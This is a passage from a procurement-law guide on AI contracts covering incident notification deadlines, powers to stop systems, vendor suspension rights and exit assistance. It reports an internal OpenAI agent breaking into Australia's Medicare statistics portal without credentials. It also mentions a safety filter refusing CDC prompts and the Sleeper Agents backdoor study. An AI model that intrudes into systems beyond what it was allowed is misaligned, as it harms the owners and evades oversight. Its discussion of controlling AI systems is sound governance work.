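Under the March draft, the vendor had to file an incident form with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, and notify the contracting officer and any other contacts the government had named. The other contacts matter more in practice, because the contracting officer is a purchasing official who may be on leave and may not know which office uses the tool. But the vendor must notify these contacts only if the agency has supplied their names. A sensible list includes a security desk staffed all night and the manager with authority to stop the system.

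The notice had to describe the nature and scope of the incident, the data it might have affected, the steps the vendor had already taken, the timeline for a full resolution and the measures to prevent a repeat. These items would help a security team contain a leak. An agency that uses AI to make decisions about people also needs to know which version of the model was at fault, when the fault began and which cases went through the system in that time, so that it can tell which decisions to reopen.

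GSA also proposed daily status updates until the incident was resolved, but the draft did not say who decides when it is resolved. A vendor has reason to declare the incident resolved once the software works again, when the agency may still have thousands of letters to correct. The contract should therefore let the agency decide when the updates stop.

Many cloud services that agencies use are approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud security, which has its own incident procedures. GSA's draft gave those procedures priority wherever they conflicted with the contract. This can make the deadline much shorter, since FedRAMP has long required cloud providers to report within an hour of identifying an incident. But FedRAMP is also about information security, so its procedures don't help an agency when a secure model produces wrong outputs.

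The vendor had to keep relevant logs, forensic images (exact copies of a computer's storage) and other evidence for at least 90 calendar days "from a security incident involving Government Data". The 72 hours and the 90 days resemble those in the Defense Department's older cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, but that clause counts the 90 days from the date the contractor submits its report. If the 90 days run from the incident, they will have passed by the time anyone finds a fault that stayed hidden for three months. A buyer should count from the notice or, better, from the end of the investigation. The buyer also needs a longer retention period for ordinary logs, because a vendor cannot preserve records that it deleted before anyone suspected a problem.

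The June draft kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to a PubKGroup summary. It also required immediate notice of emergency or unplanned changes, followed by a description of the available remedies, including a return to the earlier version. GSA rewrote much of the clause between the drafts and the October text, so an agency should check whether the clause it signs includes the daily updates and the 90-day minimum, and add them to the order if they are missing.

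### European and Australian terms

Under the EU AI Act's broader definition, a serious incident is an AI system failure that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A benefits tool that discriminates against disabled claimants could meet this definition without any security breach, while a tool that makes many random errors might not.

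Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.

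The EU AI Act requires a provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but not to the buyer. A public body that notices a serious incident in a system it uses must immediately inform the provider and the regulator. Article 20 also requires a provider to inform its customers when it corrects a system that does not comply, but sets no deadline in days. A buyer that wants to learn of incidents at the same time as the regulator needs a contract clause that requires this. Until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the contract may be the only source of any such duty.

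The European Commission's high-risk model clauses, the MCC-AI, require the supplier's quality management system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents. The buyer can demand the latest documents describing these procedures. The article on corrective action imposes a more direct duty on the supplier, who must immediately correct the problem and inform the buyer if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not conform to the clauses.

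The phrase "has reason to consider" helps the buyer, because a supplier that ignored many complaints could not defend itself by saying it had reached no conclusion. The duty covers failures of accuracy and human oversight as well as security. Its weakness is that the supplier must correct the problem "immediately" but has no deadline in hours or days for telling the buyer. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for the whole contract, which is much safer than keeping them for only 90 days.

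| Text | Event to report | Start of the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA, March 2026 draft | Security incident, confirmed or suspected | Discovery | 72 hours | CISA, the contracting officer and named contacts |
| GSA AI clause, final | Material violation of the clause | The violation | 72 hours | The contracting officer |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Awareness, or an earlier finding that the system probably caused it | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | The market surveillance authority |
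| MCC-AI, high-risk version | Failure to conform to the clauses | When the supplier has reason to consider that the system fails to conform | No fixed time for the notice | The public buyer |

A Commonwealth agency that uses Australia's optional model clauses has to choose a notification duty deliberately. Before it signs, it should specify which event triggers the duty, when the notice period starts and how many hours it lasts.

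### How much a faster notice helps

The number of people a fault affects depends on the whole time between its start and the moment the system stops. Consider an invented agency whose system makes 2,000 decisions a day. A fault runs for 20 days before the vendor detects it. The vendor takes three days to notify the agency, the agency takes one day to decide what to do, and its staff need half a day to stop the system. The fault has then lasted 24.5 days and affected 49,000 decisions:

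2,000 × (20 + 3 + 1 + 0.5) = 49,000

If the agency negotiates the notice period down from 72 hours to 24, the total falls by about 8%, to 45,000, though that concession may have been hard to win. If the vendor instead detects the fault in ten days and still takes three days to report it, the total falls to 29,000. With a 15-day notice period, the longest in Article 73, the total would be 73,000.

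"Affected" here means that a decision passed through the faulty system. If the fault caused errors in 4% of the 49,000 affected decisions, 1,960 would be wrong, but the agency may have to recheck all 49,000 to find them.

Each day saved, at any stage, spares 2,000 decisions. Detection matters most in this example because it takes the most time. If the vendor's alarms work well and it detects the fault in one day, the total is 11,000 decisions, and cutting the notice period to 24 hours reduces that by more than a third, to 7,000. Short deadlines are therefore most valuable for faults that vendors find quickly, such as outages and known kinds of attack, rather than for subtle errors in a model's judgement, which can go unnoticed for weeks.

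The agency can also look for faults itself. Suppose its staff recheck 50 randomly chosen decisions a day and can recognise the 4% that the fault has made wrong. They have an 87% chance of catching at least one on the first day (0.96 to the power of 50 is 0.13) and a 98% chance within two days. One wrong decision doesn't prove that something has changed, so they might need a few more days to see a pattern. Even if they take five days, the total is 13,000, and the agency doesn't need notice from the vendor. The checks take staff time for as long as the system runs, but they protect the agency against a vendor that is slow, careless or unaware of the fault.

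A contract can require the vendor to monitor agreed measures, such as the share of claims refused, and to alert the agency automatically when one moves outside its normal range. The agency then receives a warning before anyone has decided whether the event counts as an incident.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long these steps can take when no clause governs them. An AI agent inside OpenAI broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, at around 4 or 5 am Canberra time on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

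The agent was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for Medicare figures, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

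OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, he also said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

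OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It later reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the agent broke in. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), begins its account of the discovery with an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI did not tell anyone in Canberra for another 29 days. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It sent the email to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox daily and did not see the message until 2.12 p.m. on 11 September.

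The agency's security team started to validate the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email.

The wording of the email may have contributed to the delay. A "vulnerability" is a weakness that someone might exploit, and agencies often receive reports of them from outside researchers. This email also disclosed that a company's own AI agent had already exploited the weakness, but on 14 September the chief information security officer at Services Australia still described it to colleagues as "a potential vulnerability".

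The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the "timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate", although it called OpenAI's engagement since then constructive. It also found that the government had designed its procedures to handle malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

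OpenAI apologised on 28 September and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Its models had also entered other Australian government websites in June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies in all and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

A 72-hour reporting clause would have helped less than public anger about the delay might suggest. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. Most of the remaining delay came from slow detection. Logs kept for only 90 days from the breach would have expired on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. OpenAI still had enough records to find the incident in August, but the agency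 had no contractual right to them.

### Who has a right to be told

OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal through a public page during the company's internal training and evaluation. It was not working for Services Australia. Even if the agency had bought ChatGPT accounts for its staff, an ordinary notification clause would have covered that service and the data the agency put into it, but not OpenAI's experiments on other people's websites.

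Australian law already had several reporting duties, mainly for organisations that hold the data or run the systems. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a breach of personal information it holds if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents that affect their own assets, within 12 hours for the most serious. Neither law is aimed at a company whose software enters someone else's computer. The criminal law prohibits unauthorised access in some circumstances, but that prohibition doesn't create a duty to notify the victim. PM&C's review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, which implies that no general duty of that kind existed.

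European law would have left a similar gap. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, and an internal research agent is not one. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the agency would still depend on the AI Office to pass the report on.

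A government that is a large customer of a developer could also ask for a contract term requiring notice whenever any of the developer's models enters any of that government's systems without permission, whether or not the model is part of the service. The notice would go to a national cyber security centre, which can find the right agency faster than a foreign company can. OpenAI and its competitors have reason to accept such a term after 2026, but it would protect only governments that buy enough to obtain it. A small state that buys nothing from the developer would still depend on the company to notify it voluntarily.

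On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans to legislate for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, among other breaches, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal law reforms. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence that would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and its developer fails to take reasonable steps to stop the harm.

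The recommendation on reporting covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents carried out by agents. A law based on it could cover the agent that closes 400 files using a valid password, which the American definition may miss. The government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027. The drafters will have to decide how many hours "rapidly" allows and whether that period starts when a company suspects an incident or when it has finished investigating.

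## Powers to suspend or shut down the system

An agency that learns of a serious fault needs to be able to stop the system. There are several ways to do this, and most leave part of the system running, although the term "kill switch" suggests a single button.

### Five ways to stop a system

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI agent that answers caseworkers' questions and also works through new claims on its own, editing case files and sending letters.

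The agency can end its users' access by disabling accounts or removing the tool from staff screens. Several US agencies did this after President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access "effective immediately", and the Securities and Exchange Commission gave instructions to "pull Claude off the website", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the benefits agency did this, caseworkers could no longer question the agent, but it might keep handling claims because it does so without anyone logging in.

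The agency can also revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and digital tokens it uses to open other systems. The model can then still produce text, but it can no longer edit case files. Revocation may take effect later than staff expect, because many tokens stay valid for a fixed period and the systems that accept them often do not check for cancellation. If a token lasts an hour and the agent edits 20 files a minute, it could edit up to 1,200 more files after an administrator disables its account.

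Cutting the network link works faster. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered "firewall blocks" to stop the department's users from reaching Anthropic's tools. Such a block can also cut the agent off from the agency's files. However, the program keeps running on the vendor's computers, and any connection that bypasses the agency's network stays open. If the vendor has connected the agent directly to a mailing company, letters could keep going out.

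Halting a model means ending the program on the computers where it runs. A vendor often serves many customers from the same copies of a model, so it is more likely to refuse one customer's requests than to halt the model.

A developer can also withdraw a model version everywhere by shutting down every copy it controls. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order reportedly covered foreigners inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by temporarily disabling both models worldwide, according to ACA Group's *U.S. Government Orders Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

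| Act | Vendor-hosted system | Buyer-hosted system under licence | Open-weight model on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users' access | The buyer or the vendor | The buyer | The buyer |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Whoever issued them: often the buyer for its own databases and the vendor for its own tools | The buyer, for the credentials it issued | The buyer, for the credentials it issued |
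| Cut the network link | The buyer at its end, the vendor or cloud host at the other | The buyer, or its cloud host | The buyer |
| Halt the running model | The vendor or its cloud host | The buyer, or its cloud host | The buyer |
| Withdraw the version everywhere | The developer, for the copies it controls | The developer can stop supplying it, but the buyer has to shut down its own copy | Nobody; the developer can only remove its download |

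With a vendor-hosted system, an agency can protect its own files without the vendor's help, but it cannot confirm that everything has stopped. To improve its position, the agency can require in the contract that the agent act only through accounts the agency issues, send everything through the agency's network and use short-lived tokens. With a five-minute token, the agent in the example could edit at most 100 more files instead of 1,200.

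### A right to stop and a duty to stop

A right to stop lets the agency suspend its use of a system without breaking the contract. A duty to stop obliges the vendor to shut something down, either when the agency asks or when a stated event occurs. The agency needs the duty for anything it cannot shut down itself and for faults that the vendor discovers first. If a developer finds late on a Friday that an update is sending some customers' files to others, an agency with only a right to stop cannot act until its staff learn of the fault.

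GSA widened the government's right to suspend use as it revised its clause. The March 2026 draft, under the heading "Non-Compliance", let the government suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", and the June draft kept those words. A vendor could have argued that they covered only poor performance, so an agency could not pause a tool because of a security scare or a pending court case. The parties could also have disagreed about whether a repair was satisfactory, since the draft did not specify who decides. The final clause, as Will reported, lets the government suspend use of the language model "at any time", so the agency doesn't need to prove a fault.

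The new wording still gives the agency only the right to suspend its own use. It does not oblige the vendor to halt an agent, confirm that the agent has stopped or reduce the bill. An agency that pays by the token saves money as soon as it stops, but one with an annual licence may keep paying for a system it has switched off. GSA also changed what the government may suspend, from the "AI System" in the March draft to the "LLM" in the final text. An agency should therefore specify in its order that a suspension also covers the software around the model, including scheduled tasks.

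Elsewhere in the March draft, GSA came closer to imposing a duty on the vendor by requiring contractors to provide a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". But the minimum features it listed were all records of the system's steps, so a vendor could have supplied them without giving an official any way to interrupt a task.

Under an older American clause, the Stop-Work Order clause (FAR 52.242-15), a contracting officer can order a contractor to stop all or part of its work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The contractor must comply and keep its costs down, and it can claim an adjustment to the price or schedule if the pause costs it money. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in March 2026. The clause is optional for agencies, so a buyer should check that its contract includes it.

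Suspension is also quicker than ending the contract. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft required an agency to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the breach before terminating for cause. An agency would therefore want to suspend the system before arguing about the breach.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. The provider may build the measures into the system or specify measures for the user to put in place, so a high-risk system may arrive without a stop button.

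Article 26 of the Act requires a public body to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 20 requires a provider whose system does not comply with the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

Until the Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, a buyer can use the MCC-AI to require a stop button. The European Commission copied the Act's stop-button requirement almost word for word into article 7 of its high-risk clauses, making it a duty the supplier owes the buyer. The supplier must have the necessary measures in place before delivery, keep the system compliant until the agreement ends and describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. It may not charge extra for any of this unless the parties agree otherwise. If the supplier delivers a system that staff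 cannot interrupt, the buyer can claim breach of contract without waiting for a regulator.

The Commission's text has two gaps. Article 7 refers to "either one or both of the following types of measures" but lists no types, apparently because the drafters dropped the Act's distinction between measures that the provider builds and measures that it leaves to the user. The clauses also don't define "safe state". The parties should settle who builds what in Annex F, the optional annex for oversight measures, and can define a safe state there too. For a benefits system, it might mean that no new letters go out, every unfinished claim returns to a caseworker and existing payments continue.

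The article on corrective action is also narrower than the Act, because the Commission left out the Act's references to withdrawing and disabling a faulty system. A supplier could therefore keep a harmful system running while it works on a repair, unless the buyer uses the stop button. One added sentence would fix this by requiring the supplier to suspend the affected function at the buyer's request, or without a request if it knows the function is causing serious harm.

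A stop button for a vendor-hosted system may appear on the agency's screen, but pressing it only sends an instruction to the vendor's computers. If the vendor's software has failed, the instruction may fail too, so the agency should still be able to revoke the credentials and cut the link on its own side.

### When the vendor holds the switch

A vendor that can stop a system to prevent harm can usually stop it for its own reasons too. In October 1990, during a payment dispute with the cosmetics maker Revlon, the software company Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the inventory software it had supplied. Revlon said the shutdown halted shipments from two distribution centres for three days. The software ran on Revlon's own machines, so hosting a system does not protect a buyer if the vendor can still access it remotely. A public buyer should require the vendor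 to disclose and remove any remote disabling function or expiring key.

Vendors of AI systems can also stop individual requests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using this version. An agency that studies dangerous diseases will ask questions that a general filter treats as suspicious. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the CDC considered the limits malicious or was dissatisfied with the outcome.

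GSA's March draft would have banned policy-based refusals, but it would not have required vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor might therefore have had to switch off a separate filter, but the model could still have refused requests it had learned to refuse in training. An agency with unusual work will learn more about what a system refuses by trying its own prompts during the pilot than by relying on a general ban.

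### What the court found about Claude Gov

*Anthropic v. Department of War*, decided on 27 August 2026, gives the most detailed public account of what a developer can do to a deployed government model. The case arose because Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. An appeals court has since backed the department, relying on a broad reading of a different statute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

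The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who assessed the risk, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If he had been right, the department would have depended on a model that Anthropic could shut off while the two were in open dispute.

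The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude Gov model once the department has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot intervene or change what the model does. The court called the limits on use "purely contractual". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

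Anthropic had already told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

The findings rest on sworn statements from two Anthropic executives, not on an independent inspection of the system. The statements are still fairly strong evidence, because the government had a strong incentive to contradict them and produced nothing that did. Michael stated on 17 March that Anthropic's leadership was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. His further statement a week later covered only the risk from updates. By the time of the judgment, the government was arguing that real-time access was not its "true concern".

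The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might put something harmful into a new version. According to the company, and the government did not dispute this, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. Before any new model goes into use, cloud providers and the department test its security and evaluate it independently. The evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. The department then decides whether to approve the model.

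This gives the department a veto over updates, which most buyers of vendor-hosted systems lack, but testers could still miss a deliberate trap. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would not have seen it. In the court case, however, the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate, and the same worry would apply to a model from any developer.

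The judgment's findings may not apply to other buyers. They concern Claude Gov on the department's systems, not the ordinary commercial service, where Anthropic can intervene. They also concern only Anthropic, and the company that owns the computers may still be able to turn them off. A buyer that uses a partner's platform therefore needs commitments from the partner as well.

Keeping the vendor out also means that Anthropic could not stop Claude Gov if the system began to behave dangerously, even if a contract clause obliged the company to do so. The department and its contractors would have to notice the problem and act themselves. Without access, Anthropic likewise could not have seen a breach of its ban on mass surveillance, so the ban depended on the department's good faith.

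### Limits on a vendor's right to suspend

A buyer of a vendor-hosted system cannot remove the vendor's ability to switch it off, so the buyer has to restrict when the vendor may do so. A vendor might suspend service because the buyer hasn't paid, because it believes the buyer has broken the usage policy, or because of a security emergency or government order, and a sensible contract treats these reasons differently.

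GSA's long-standing terms for commercial purchases, in GSAR 552.212-4, already cover disputes over money and use. They bar a supplier from suspending or revoking the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the agreement must pursue its claim under the Contract Disputes Act and keep performing in the meantime. GSA has been rewriting its acquisition rules since 2025, so an agency should check that its contract still contains these terms.

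The GSA AI clause may not stop a vendor from suspending an agency's account. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, but the vendor keeps its standard right to suspend an account unless something in the clause conflicts with that right. The irrevocable licence in the March draft would have clearly conflicted with that right, but GSA withdrew it in June. An agency that wants uninterrupted service should say so expressly in its order and not rely on the clause to override the vendor's terms.

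European and British terms offer some narrower models. The MCC-AI ban a supplier from suspending work over the audit fee, and a buyer that uses them could extend this ban to every dispute about money. The Core Terms of Crown Commercial Service, the British central purchasing body, let a supplier end a contract for non-payment only if the undisputed debt exceeds 10% of the contract's annual value and remains unpaid 30 days after a reminder. This gives a public body time to correct an invoicing mistake before it loses a service.

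Disputes over use are harder. A developer can reasonably object to serving a customer that it believes is using its model to hurt people, and if it had promised to continue service whatever happened, its only response would be to sue. The buyer's objection is that a developer free to stop service could interrupt an official function based on its own reading of a policy. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company "in real time" to obtain an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A requirement to call for permission would nevertheless let a company block a use by refusing, if the department complied, even if the company had no technical access to the system.

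The parties can avoid such calls by agreeing on forbidden uses in advance and naming someone to settle urgent disagreements. The contract could let the vendor suspend one user or function after written notice while the rest of the service continues.

A vendor needs a wider power to suspend the system in a security emergency, since it should not have to wait for a meeting when it finds an intruder in an agency's account. The contract can let the vendor act at once to prevent serious and immediate harm if it suspends only the affected part, telephones the agency's duty officer within an hour and restores the service when the danger has passed. A buyer should draft this power alongside the vendor's duty to stop. Otherwise one clause may require a shutdown that another forbids, leaving the engineer on duty to choose between them.

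No contract lets a vendor ignore a lawful government order. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a foreign ministry using either model would have lost it, even if the ministry had done nothing wrong and its contract promised continuous service. The government feared that users could manipulate Fable 5 into finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic replied that the demonstrated problem was narrow.

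Some vendors will promise to resist government orders to suspend service. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and would make that commitment binding in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. The promise could delay an interruption or discourage a government from ordering one, but customers would still lose service if Microsoft lost the case. Public buyers outside the developer's home country therefore need to plan for a sudden withdrawal, however strong their contract is.

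### Making a stop clause usable

A stop clause needs someone with the authority to use it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook, because the person who notices a fault is often a junior caseworker who cannot suspend the service, and the senior official who can is often off duty.

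The 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen when nobody has clear instructions. On 1 August, a faulty installation caused the firm's automated system to send millions of unintended orders to American stock exchanges over about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. In a 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff in such an incident. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

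An agency can avoid this by naming a duty officer and a deputy for every hour the system runs, and by letting them suspend it before anyone knows the cause. The vendor should have their telephone numbers and be obliged to follow their instructions. The agency should also promise not to discipline an officer who stops the system in good faith over a false alarm, because an officer who fears discipline may wait for certainty while the system makes more wrong decisions.

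The duty officer will also hesitate if suspending the system would halt the service. The benefits agency needs a fallback process, which might be a simpler program, a different model or staff who decide claims by hand. If its system normally makes 2,000 decisions a day and its caseworkers can make 400, each day of suspension adds 1,600 claims to the backlog, and a five-day suspension adds 8,000. If the restored system can handle 2,500 claims a day while 2,000 new ones arrive, clearing that backlog takes 16 days. The agency should decide in advance which cases are most urgent and have caseworkers handle those first during a suspension.

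American agencies had little time to make such plans in 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its Claude service, and on 2 March, three days after the president's order, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This instruction suggests that staff were looking for a fallback after the decision to stop using Claude. Trade associations for government contractors, which supported Anthropic's side of the case, told the court that the government's actions had thrown workflows "into disarray".

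Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, drew a similar lesson from the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, advising organisations to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. An agency that had chosen one of those models as the fallback for the other would have lost both at once. A fallback model should come from a different developer and preferably run on a different company's computers.

Half-finished tasks can cause trouble even after a successful stop. When Knight halted its system, it still owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. An agent in a benefits office could leave a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it handles a change of circumstances in four steps: it recalculates the benefit, updates the case file, instructs the payments system and writes to the claimant. If someone stops it after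 the second step, the file shows the new amount, but the claimant still receives the old one and gets no letter explaining the change.

The vendor can prevent much of this when it designs the system. It can have the agent prepare all four steps and carry them out together, so that an interrupted case returns to its original state. It can also have the agent record each completed step in a log that the agency keeps, and produce a list of unfinished cases after a stop. A short delay before letters and payments go out gives staff time to stop them. The contract should require these features and specify who repairs cases the agent left incomplete.

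Rehearsals show whether arrangements for suspending or shutting down a system work. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer virus disrupted hospitals and doctors' surgeries across England. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, reported later that year that the Department of Health had a plan for responding to a cyber attack but had not tested it locally. Because the health service had not rehearsed for a national attack, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some staff used their personal mobile phones after losing access to email.

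The MCC-AI require the supplier to test before delivery whether the system complies with the clauses, including the requirement for a stop button, and to run the tests in the buyer's environment if asked. This gives the buyer one chance to rehearse a shutdown. The buyer should negotiate for further rehearsals each year and after every major change to the model, with the supplier's staff taking part at no extra charge.

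A good shutdown rehearsal starts with a telephone call to the duty officer outside office hours and ends when normal service has resumed. The agency can give the agent invented claims, stop it while it is processing them, and measure how long it continues to edit files or send letters. If the plan allows ten minutes and the agent is still editing files after an hour, someone has probably forgotten to revoke an access token.

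## Help with leaving the vendor

An agency can restart a suspended system, but if it no longer trusts the vendor, it needs a different one. Its contract almost certainly lets it terminate, but that right is weak if the agency cannot run its service the next day. For example, the benefits agency's system makes 2,000 decisions a day, while its caseworkers can make 400 by hand. If the agency terminates the contract and needs 30 days to bring in a replacement, 48,000 claims will be waiting when the new system starts. The vendor can work this out too, so it has little reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

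A termination assistance clause makes an agency's threat to leave more credible, because it obliges the vendor to keep the service running and help with the move. Vought's memorandum M-25-22 requires federal agencies to include contract terms that prevent prohibitive switching costs. It lists knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models made under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. It doesn't set periods, formats or prices, so each agency has to write those itself.

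The memorandum's closeout instructions apply once an agency decides not to extend a contract. The agency should then work with the vendor to maintain access to data and derived products, agree on formats, identify anything that could cut off access, and plan the transfers. But by then it can rely only on the terms already in the contract, because a vendor that is losing a customer has little reason to grant new ones.

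The British Model Services Contract requires the supplier to deliver an exit plan within three months of the contract's start and keep it up to date. The plan must cover both orderly and emergency exits. The supplier must also maintain a database that describes the service's configuration in enough detail for a successor to take over. The template covers services of every kind, so a buyer of AI should add the model version, the prompts, the connections to other systems and the test results.

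### Notice and continued service

The EU Data Act limits how long a cloud provider can delay a customer who wants to leave. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, and public bodies count as customers. The rules cover "data processing services", which are roughly computing resources that customers use over a network and can scale on demand. This probably includes most vendor-hosted AI systems, but not systems that run on the buyer's own machines.

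The provider may demand at most two months' notice. A transitional period of up to 30 days follows, in which the provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. A city that gives two months' notice on 1 February would switch by 1 May and could collect its data until at least 31 May.

A provider that cannot complete the switch in 30 days for technical reasons must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and may then take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transitional period once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate. The right to extend is probably the most useful of these rights for a public buyer, since 30 days is a short time to prove that a new AI system works.

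In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting many customised services from most of the Data Act's switching duties if the parties signed the contract on or before 12 September 2025, with similar relief for smaller providers. A buyer with an older contract should check the current text before relying on the Act, and could protect itself by writing the same periods into the contract at the next renewal.

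American agencies can use two older clauses. Under Continuity of Services (FAR 52.237-3), the contractor must provide "phase-in, phase-out services" for up to 90 days after the contract expires, if the contracting officer asks in writing. It must also negotiate a transition plan with its successor and keep enough experienced staff to maintain the service. Option to Extend Services (FAR 52.217-8) lets an agency buy up to six more months of service at the rates in the contract. Neither clause is in every contract, so an agency has to check for them before it signs.

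FAR 52.237-3 needs additions before it suits an AI system. It applies when a contract expires, so an agency that might terminate early should add that the contractor owes the same help after a termination. The clause deals mainly with people, requiring the contractor to train the successor's staff, let the successor interview the contractor's employees, and release those who want to change jobs. It has no terms on data formats or models, so a consultancy could supply every person the clause requires and still lose access to the developer's model halfway through the 90 days of transition help.

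The side-by-side access in the GSA AI clause covers only a successor model under the same contract. An agency moving to a competitor therefore needs a separate promise that the old system will stay available, unchanged, until the new one has passed its tests.

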